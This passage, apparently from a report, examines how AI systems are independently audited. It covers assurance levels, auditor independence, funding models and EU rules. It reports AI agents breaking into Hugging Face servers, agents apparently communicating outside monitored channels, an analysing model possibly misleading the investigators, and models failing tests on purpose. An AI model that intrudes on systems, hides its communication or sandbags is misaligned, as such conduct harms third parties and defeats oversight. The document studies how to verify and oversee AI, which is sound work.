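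TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder later told police that his staff hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. By the time the French authorities discovered the silicone in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received hers in Germany in 2008. PIP was insolvent by the time she had them removed, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). She therefore claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using approved silicone.

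The court ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices. It left national courts to decide whether those people could sue (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Defective medical devices*).

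National courts ruled differently. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In 2018, France's highest civil court overturned a judgment that had cleared TÜV Rheinland, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent, though the litigation continued.

PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland too, as the company has said. But under the 2017 ruling, notified bodies had to act on evidence and had no general duty to look for it, so a body that checked less was less likely to find evidence that required it to act. The EU's current rules for medical devices require unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests on samples.

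The verifier could use the bank's list of payments to check the claims agent's log, much as PIP's invoices might have been used to check PIP. The software firm can't edit the bank's records, though it may be able to edit the log. If the bank shows 412 large payments in October and the log shows 400, the verifier knows that the log is incomplete before anyone explains it.

### What each kind of access can support

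| Access | A claim it can support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The agent held the money in 2,995 test emails | The agent behaves differently outside the test |
| Internal model data, such as written reasoning or activity inside the model | The model showed no sign of failing a test on purpose | The signs are ones nobody knows how to read |
| Documents | The software firm has a rule for approving changes to prompts | Nobody follows the rule |
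| Staff interviews | Engineers follow the rule even when a deadline is close | Staff don't know about a problem or are afraid to mention it |
| Logs | The agent made no unapproved payments in October | Somebody deleted entries, or the log never covered some actions |
| Internally deployed models | Versions that only the software firm uses have the same limits | The firm has not disclosed every version |

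"Black-box" access means access to a model's outputs alone, "white-box" means full access to its internals, and Brundage and colleagues use "gray-box" for anything in between.

The last row of the table matters most for developers of advanced models, which often use models internally before releasing them or without ever releasing them. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for a common mistake in which an auditor establishes that a company's main product is well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company. For example, the software firm might give its own engineers a version of the claims agent that can edit bank details.

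To check some claims, the auditor also needs a version of the model that no customer will use. For example, finding out how much a model could help a criminal if its safeguards failed requires a copy with the safeguards off.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe audits of a whole company that develops frontier AI, although the lowest focuses on one of its systems.

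| Level | Typical access | Duration | Assumption about deception | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs and written reasoning from several versions, plus a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements are largely true | The auditor found no glaring problems in one system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some internal model data, samples of training logs, safety documents, past incidents and staff interviews | Months | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are representative | The company's practice matches its policies in the areas the auditor examined |
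| AAL-3, high | Every model, the training data and any decision the auditor wants to examine | Years | The company may conceal things, but the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The conclusion is very likely true, barring sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous | The company will take any opportunity to cheat | The company is complying even if it has tried to evade the checks |

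They recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. As an example, they define a leading developer as one that has produced, within the past year, a system no more than three months behind the best. They don't say who should have to meet the two higher levels, which they think may eventually be necessary for agreements between rival countries such as the US and China.

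The column on deception matters most. PIP could probably have passed an audit at AAL-1, because an auditor at that level mostly believes what the company says. It might also have passed at AAL-2 if the auditor had sampled the wrong records. Readers can't tell from the word "audited" alone how well an audit could detect deception, so Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level.

### Six days at OpenAI

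An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how much access a developer may give outside investigators. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

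The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done between June 26 and July 13, and why. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

METR thinks investigators of such incidents should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, they got part of this:

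- They could not run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.
- They read about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, but had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.
- They spoke with nine researchers in some depth.
- They did not investigate how training had led to the behaviour.

OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger one. To check the new set for gaps, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the message board the agents had shared and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity in that period.

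This is a good way to test evidence that somebody else has selected, and the claims agent's verifier could do the same with payments and log entries. But OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board, so the test could not reveal activity missing from both sources, and the investigators found signs that agents had communicated elsewhere.

The text was too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators noticed that it sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

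On September 9, US Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigation. His letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. According to the investigators, however, the agreed period was 18 days, although nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, and OpenAI provided more data when they asked for it. The letter also mentions nearly 20,000 posts, apparently from OpenAI's agents, that other researchers had found on an abandoned German website. METR's investigation covered only one incident, so its findings can be accurate and still leave most of that activity unexplained.

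### Objections on cost, security and feasibility

Deep access is expensive. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These figures may be too low for complicated cases, because METR's team used about $400,000 worth of free model time in six days, not counting salaries.

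Brundage and colleagues reply that automation and reusable tools could reduce the cost, though they concede that auditors may spend the savings on more computing. They would also not use the higher levels where a mistake would do little harm. A $1 million audit would be far too expensive for a claims agent that costs $200,000 to verify, but it is a small expense for a company that spends billions on its models.

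Security is a harder objection. Each additional person who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could leak them. An auditor with several clients could also carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. The usual answer is to have auditors examine the evidence at the developer's site, so that nothing valuable leaves it.

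The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, may also be impossible for now. An employee could switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model out on a USB stick, and an auditor would have to show that nobody had. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They proposed research on tracking how companies use their computing power, rewards for whistleblowers, and trial audits.

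That is a research plan, and it doesn't yet answer the objection. Until it succeeds, no auditor can rule out deliberate deception by a frontier developer, and auditors should not imply otherwise in their reports. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, and may benefit if demand for audits grows, which makes their doubts about the higher levels more credible.

### Protecting secrets without weakening the check

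The simplest protection is **on-site review**, in which the verifier reads sensitive material at the builder's premises or on a device the builder supplies. But the builder may then see what the verifier is looking for, so Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that prevent the auditor from removing secrets and the company from watching or influencing the tests.

**Clean rooms** come from company mergers. Before a deal closes, a small team studies the other company's confidential data in an isolated space. Its members take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give them an unfair advantage. A verifier could assign one team to the software firm's code and another to a rival's.

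A verifier can also limit what its own staff know. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets a codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its outputs. Staff log in to most services from approved devices, and new employees practise handling awkward questions in mock interviews.

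Cryptography might eventually reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else about it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps each side's information private during tests, but only on small models not in commercial use.

Confidentiality limits what readers can learn. METR tells its staff not to make sweeping comments about developers based on private information. This prevents leaks, but it also means people who have seen inside several companies can't freely say which is the most careless.

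Redaction does less harm if readers know about it. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face report, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. According to a statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

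The verifier should also have a **duty to report limits on its scope**. Brundage and colleagues want reports to list what the auditor did not examine and why, including any refusal of access. If a company refuses without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may do. Suppose the software firm won't release the night-shift logs. The verifier could write one of these:

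- "The verifier found no unapproved payments." This is true but misleading.
- "The verifier found no unapproved payments by day. The software firm refused to supply the night logs, so there is no finding for nights."
- "The approval control does not pass, because the software firm refused to supply the night logs and gave no reason."

The second is enough if the firm is trying to solve a real privacy problem. Otherwise the third is better, because a firm that expects to fail would be glad to have no finding.

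### Who may change or stop a report

A builder may have the right to correct errors, remove secrets or approve the whole text. The first is nearly always useful, but the last allows the builder to suppress a bad result. METR accepted different terms for three pieces of work published in 2026:

| Work | What the companies could do to the public text |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve it |
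| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms |
| Frontier Risk Report | Each company could remove or anonymise its own non-public information, but none could veto the report |

The third is the most independent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could operate without permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR showed the companies a draft as a courtesy a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

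But any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its information. Suppose a verifier assesses ten companies on these terms and finds serious faults in three, which then leave. The public would read about the seven sound companies and never learn that three others had been assessed.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with developers, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face work, but it could still have lost future access. In the condition for honest reporting, q × L > V, the value V of keeping a client can therefore be large even when the client pays nothing.

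Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors, respond to draft findings and have their objections recorded. The board and senior executives would receive the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. The company could publish a summary if the auditor attested that it was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions.

A verifier may also need a way to report problems to someone other than the builder. US securities law provides one for financial auditors. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and management doesn't deal with it, the auditor must tell the company's board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC, and if it doesn't, the auditor must. Some AI laws also set reporting duties and deadlines.

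The insurer's contract could similarly let the verifier send critical findings to the insurer's board on the day it tells the software firm. Otherwise, the firm might ask the verifier not to report the leftover login, which can edit bank details, until after a contract renewal. Engineers may talk less openly to a verifier that can report them to someone powerful. Sending only critical findings directly to the board would reduce this problem, and the firm could add its response within a few days.

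### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A generous access agreement is of little use if employees are afraid to talk to the verifier. That concern became public in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early reports suggested that some sensitive material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

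OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

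The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers say they fear that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urge the company to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside.

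The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it something that a policy forbids. But other employees could become more cautious without knowing who is right. An engineer who thinks that one wrong sentence to METR could end their career is safest answering only what METR asks, and METR may not know what to ask.

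The insurer could reduce this risk before verification starts. Its contract could list what the software firm's engineers may tell the verifier, name someone who can advise on doubtful cases the same day, and protect anyone who follows that advice. If the firm later accuses an engineer of saying too much, someone outside the engineer's chain of command should decide whether the engineer broke the rules.

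## Who chooses and pays the verifier

A builder that can discipline its engineers for talking to the verifier can often replace the verifier too. Whether it can depends on who holds four powers, which contracts and laws tend to treat as one:

- **selecting** the verifier
- **paying** it
- **setting the fee**
- **dismissing** it.

Different parties can hold these powers. For example, the insurer could pay for verification of the claims agent but let the software firm pick the verifier. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen's *Going pro?* (2025) calls an auditor a third party only if it has no contract with the company it audits. A verifier hired by the software firm would be a second party under this definition, even if it met ISO/IEC's test of independence.

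### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't stop a builder with all four powers from getting the result it wants. Suppose every verifier charges the software firm $200,000, pass or fail, and the claims agent has a fault that an honest verifier would miss 20% of the time. The firm hires one verifier after another until one passes the agent, and shows the insurer only that report. If the verifiers' misses are unrelated, the chance of a pass from at least one of three is

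1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%.

With five verifiers it is 67%. Nobody has lied, and every verifier received the same fee. If the firm knows which verifier passes the most clients, it can save money by going to that one first. Strict verifiers then lose business, and the others learn that being strict loses clients.

A builder that offers $50,000 for work that costs $200,000 will attract verifiers that skip tests. One that can dismiss a verifier after seeing its draft findings can stop an unfavorable report from being completed. A builder may also influence the questions the verifier asks. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) gives the example of Pymetrics, a maker of hiring software, which helped frame its auditors' questions in a "cooperative audit".

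An insurer could prevent the simplest kind of shopping for a verifier by making the software firm register each verifier before testing starts and hand over every report. But the firm could still hire the most lenient verifier first.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when the audited company loses all four powers (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

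Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly audit. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and sent the results to the regulator. The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and one that filed false reports could lose its certification.

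The plants hired and paid their own auditors. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but the plants reported paying only about 24,000 ($480) on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

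1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. **Central payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

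Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
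| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

The last two rows suggest that auditors were inventing numbers just below the limit, and that the new system reduced this without ending it.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so the improvement was not due to better auditors.

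About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator usually kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so the others had less to fear from an honest report. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1% of readings are capped.

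### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show this, because every plant in the new system got all of its parts together. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

The evidence on accuracy pay is weaker. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to those reported under the old system. But accuracy pay began for everyone in the new system at the same time, so something else could have caused the increase.

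Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor can't measure pollution properly if the fee doesn't cover the work. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the central fund would work on its own.

They are cautious about applying their results to other industries, and there are several reasons for caution with AI:

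- Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution and often chose not to. Better incentives won't help a verifier find a fault that nobody knows how to test for.
- Back-checks need a measurement that somebody else can repeat. A second firm could rerun a fifth of the claims agent's email tests on the same version. But two competent teams could disagree about how much a model would help someone build a weapon. Accuracy pay might then reward verifiers for copying the back-checker's mistakes.
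- Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. Advanced AI has far fewer qualified verifiers, and they need time to learn each developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex settings like this.
- The regulator could punish plants severely. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of them. An honest report on an AI system may change little if nobody acts on it.

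The Gujarat system therefore seems better suited to products like the claims agent, which many firms could test in the same way, than to the most advanced models. It might also be worth the money, since Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that it cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

### Five ways to pay for verification

| Arrangement | Who selects and can dismiss the verifier | Who pays and sets the fee | Main advantage | Main weakness |
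|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder pays | The builder | The builder pays a fee it negotiates | It is quick to arrange | The builder can shop for leniency |
| Operator pays | The operator | The operator pays a fee it negotiates | The verifier doesn't need to please the builder | The operator may not care about harm to others |
| Pooled fees with random assignment | A fund, by lottery | Builders pay into the fund, which sets the fee | The verifier has no client to please | Builders may influence the fund |
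| Public funding | A public agency | The agency pays from taxes or a levy and sets the fee | The public interest decides what to check | Budgets and political priorities change |
| Mandatory liability insurance | The insurer, though the builder picks the insurer | The insurer pays and recovers the cost through premiums | The insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk | It works only for some kinds of loss |

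*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund to pay for assessments of advanced AI. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. The fund would select and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. The paper doesn't propose a lottery, but the fund could add one.

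An independent non-profit would run the fund. The first money would come through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include companies the fund would assess. If contributions were voluntary, a company could respond to a harsh report by stopping its payments, which would cut the fund's income by a fifth if there were five equal contributors. Each company could therefore threaten the body that hires the assessors, even though it couldn't dismiss an assessor itself. A compulsory levy would prevent this.

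Public funding also removes the builder's control over the verifier's income, but not all the pressure, as the FAA's dealings with Boeing showed.

Letting the operator pay the verifier works best when the operator would suffer from a bad verification. An insurer loses money when its AI agent pays a fraud ring, so it has a good reason to hire a strict verifier. It has less reason to do so when the risk is that the agent wrongly refuses urgent treatment, because patients suffer and the insurer may even save money.

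### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried audits paid for by the operator. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Most of these employers rent the tools from other companies, and rejected applicants suffer most if a tool is biased.

The city's definition of an independent auditor is in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement, and it isn't independent if it

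- has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool
- has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit.

These exclusions are sensible, but the definition doesn't cover who selects the auditor, sets its fee or can dismiss it, and in practice the employer can do all three.

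The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 35% divided by 50%, or 0.70. Under a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.80 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

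*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers theirs. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit.

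In effect, employers have a fifth power, which is to decide whether an audit happens at all. They may also withhold a bad result and accept the risk of a fine. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.80, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results didn't publish them.

People who work on these audits have described similar problems. White, a practitioner quoted in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, said several clients set their audits aside after the final rule changed a definition, reasoning that people were involved enough in their decisions. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report difficulties with data reliability, the groups that audits cover and the impact ratio. They work for Eticas, an auditing firm that has built software for complying with the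 law. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one compliance problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department responsible.

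The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

The Comptroller's review was like a back-check on the regulator, and it shows why public review alone doesn't guarantee strictness. Random assignment would stop New York employers from shopping for auditors, but it wouldn't affect an employer that says the law doesn't cover its tool. Gujarat had a milder version of this problem, since about 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year under either system. A city that wanted the Gujarat system would first need a reliable list of who has to be audited.

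### Insurance as an alternative

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI republished, objects to plans for licensed verifiers because developers would typically select and pay them. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that judged a developer too leniently would risk its own capital.

The Institute for Law & AI gives further reasons to expect insurers to act as private regulators. Safer customers cost less to cover, so an insurer that reduces risk can lower its premiums and win business. After selling a policy, it also gains from any further reduction in risk, so it has a reason to monitor the customer. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes a precedent from 1752, when Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance company in Philadelphia that encouraged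 people to build with brick.

Suppose an insurance company sells the software firm a $10 million policy covering the claims agent. If the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance each year of paying the full amount, it must charge at least $100,000 a year to break even. If it has overlooked the leftover login that can edit bank details, and the true chance is 3%, it loses an average of $200,000 a year at that price. The insurer has to pay whenever there is a covered loss, while a verifier with a fixed fee loses money only if somebody exposes its mistake and holds it responsible.

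This works only under three conditions.

**The losses must be insurable.** Liability insurance pays when the customer is legally liable, and AI developers often may not be. According to Noema, they are generally liable only if they failed to take well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm, and the victim has to prove this. There may be no well-established precautions against a new kind of accident. Some losses are also too large for anyone to pay. Trout (2024) points out that even governments could not cover an existential catastrophe.

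**Insurers must be able to price AI risks.** CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run, how they govern them or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a system for verifying customers' controls. AI insurers would therefore still need verifiers, though insurance would usefully change who hires them.

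**The insurer's potential losses must be large enough to make it careful.** Suppose a developer has a $100 million policy, and there is a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost society $100 billion. The expected cost to society is $100 million a year, so a $1 million audit that removed a tenth of the risk would be well worth buying. But the insurer's expected loss is only $100,000 a year, so it wouldn't pay for the audit. It would also have about a 99% chance of going ten years without a claim. If developers can choose their insurer, they can pick one that asks few questions, and the insurer's managers may retire before anyone discovers the mistake.

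Some proposals address the largest losses in other ways. Trout would make developers of the most powerful models join a government scheme that charges them according to their risk. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make leading developers share liability for one another's disasters. They might then insure each other, as many large US law firms do, and each would have a financial reason to monitor the others. Developers know more about advanced AI than an ordinary insurer does, but they might agree to keep standards low.

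Insurance therefore suits the claims agent quite well, since its losses are mostly financial and would appear within months. Insurance is a poor substitute for verification where the main concern is a rare catastrophe.

### When there are too few verifiers

All five arrangements need people who can do the work. The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) complained that the state's law on AI audits describes "a profession that does not exist".

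Many of the people with the skills to assess the most advanced models have worked for the developers. Koivula and Tlaie warn that these people may still own shares in a former employer, because staff usually can't sell their shares for a certain period. Others may hope to work for a company they are assessing.

Strict rules can make the shortage much worse. Suppose 100 people can verify frontier systems, and 60 of them used to work for one of four developers, 15 at each. A rule against hiring anyone who has worked for a developer leaves 40 people, or eight teams of five. A rule that only stops people from checking their former employer leaves 85 candidates for any one developer, or 17 teams, although the four developers would have to share them. Under the looser rule, however, someone who came from a rival might own shares in that rival or carry secrets between the two companies.

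Verifiers could require staff to sell their shares and to wait a year before joining a company they have assessed. Both rules are reasonable but expensive for staff. An engineer who would have to give up $2 million in shares that cannot be sold yet is unlikely to accept a $300,000 salary. The verifier could instead keep that engineer off assessments of the former employer and its direct rivals until the shares can be sold, but the engineer may then have little to do.

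Training would enlarge the pool, though slowly. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who agreed that people in this field need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how to apply these skills. *Going pro?* recommends public skills programmes and certificates with separate tracks for different specialisms, but warns that certification is "not a silver bullet". A certificate in risk management wouldn't show that its holder could get past a model's safeguards.

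A faster remedy is to use the specialists only where they are needed. An ordinary auditor can compare a list of permissions with the design documents or match payments to approvals. If each team of five needed only one frontier specialist, the 40 people who had never worked for a developer could lead 40 teams instead of eight. But nobody else on the team could spot the specialist's mistakes. Koivula and Tlaie recommend the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important work. With two specialists per team, there would be 20 teams, still more than twice the original eight.

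If the rules have to be loosened, the bans on verifiers checking their own past work and owning shares in the company being checked should probably be dropped last. A past job at a rival is usually less of a problem, especially if the verifier discloses it and someone without that connection reviews the findings.

A shortage of verifiers can help independence a little, because a verifier with a year-long waiting list loses less when a client leaves over an honest report. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that auditors may care more about their reputations in markets with only a few firms. They add that recent US history shows this isn't enough to keep reports reliable without a regulator watching the auditors.

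## How AI laws assign the roles and oversee verifiers

The insurer could probably launch its claims agent without outside verification, because AI laws focus on uses that lawmakers consider high-risk and on developers of the most advanced models. The EU, Illinois, California and Connecticut have enacted rules on outside checks. The FRONTIER Act, which would cover the whole United States, is still a bill. OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed their own verification schemes, but these are not binding.

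### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the provider, which is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An insurer that commissions an AI agent and runs it under its own brand could therefore be both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for an operator. The Act has no separate role for an adviser, so the provider is responsible for the controls even if someone else chose them.

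High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before launch, but usually not from an outsider:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and pricing health insurance | The provider |
| Biometric uses, such as identifying people at a distance or inferring their emotions | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or otherwise a notified body |
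| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever those rules require, which may be a notified body |

Under the EU AI Act, the builder of a tool that sets health-insurance premiums can launch it after declaring that it complies. If no harmonised standards were available, a tool that infers shame from a claimant's voice would need an outside assessment by a notified body. Most of those standards are still drafts. If CEN and CENELEC finish them in time, builders of biometric systems will be able to avoid the outside assessment by following them.

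According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers relied on self-assessment because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with other uses of AI. The EU therefore limited the certifiers' role "at least in an initial phase". The European Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to the other high-risk uses. Until then, there is no outside check in some of the cases where mistakes harm the builder least. For example, if a hiring tool wrongly rejects people, the applicants suffer and may never find out why.

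Article 31 bars notified bodies from the other roles. A notified body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, though they may still use systems that the body needs for its own operations. They also may not do work that could conflict with their independence, especially consultancy. For example, an adviser that wrote the controls for a biometric system could not be that system's notified body.

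The provider still chooses the notified body and pays it. But unlike most other verifiers, the notified body can legally keep a system off the market by refusing it a certificate. National authorities designate notified bodies and can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation. The bodies must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on their liability.

These assessments become compulsory only when the EU's postponed high-risk rules start, in December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products, August 2028.

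### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

Notified bodies have no part in checking general-purpose models. Under the voluntary code of practice, developers of the most capable models commit to using qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own tests. Each developer chooses its evaluators and may do without them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the code's process, or if the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days.

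That exception is realistic because few people can do this work, but a developer could abuse it by advertising terms that no good evaluator would accept. A developer that finds no evaluator has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

### Illinois requires an audit but doesn't license auditors

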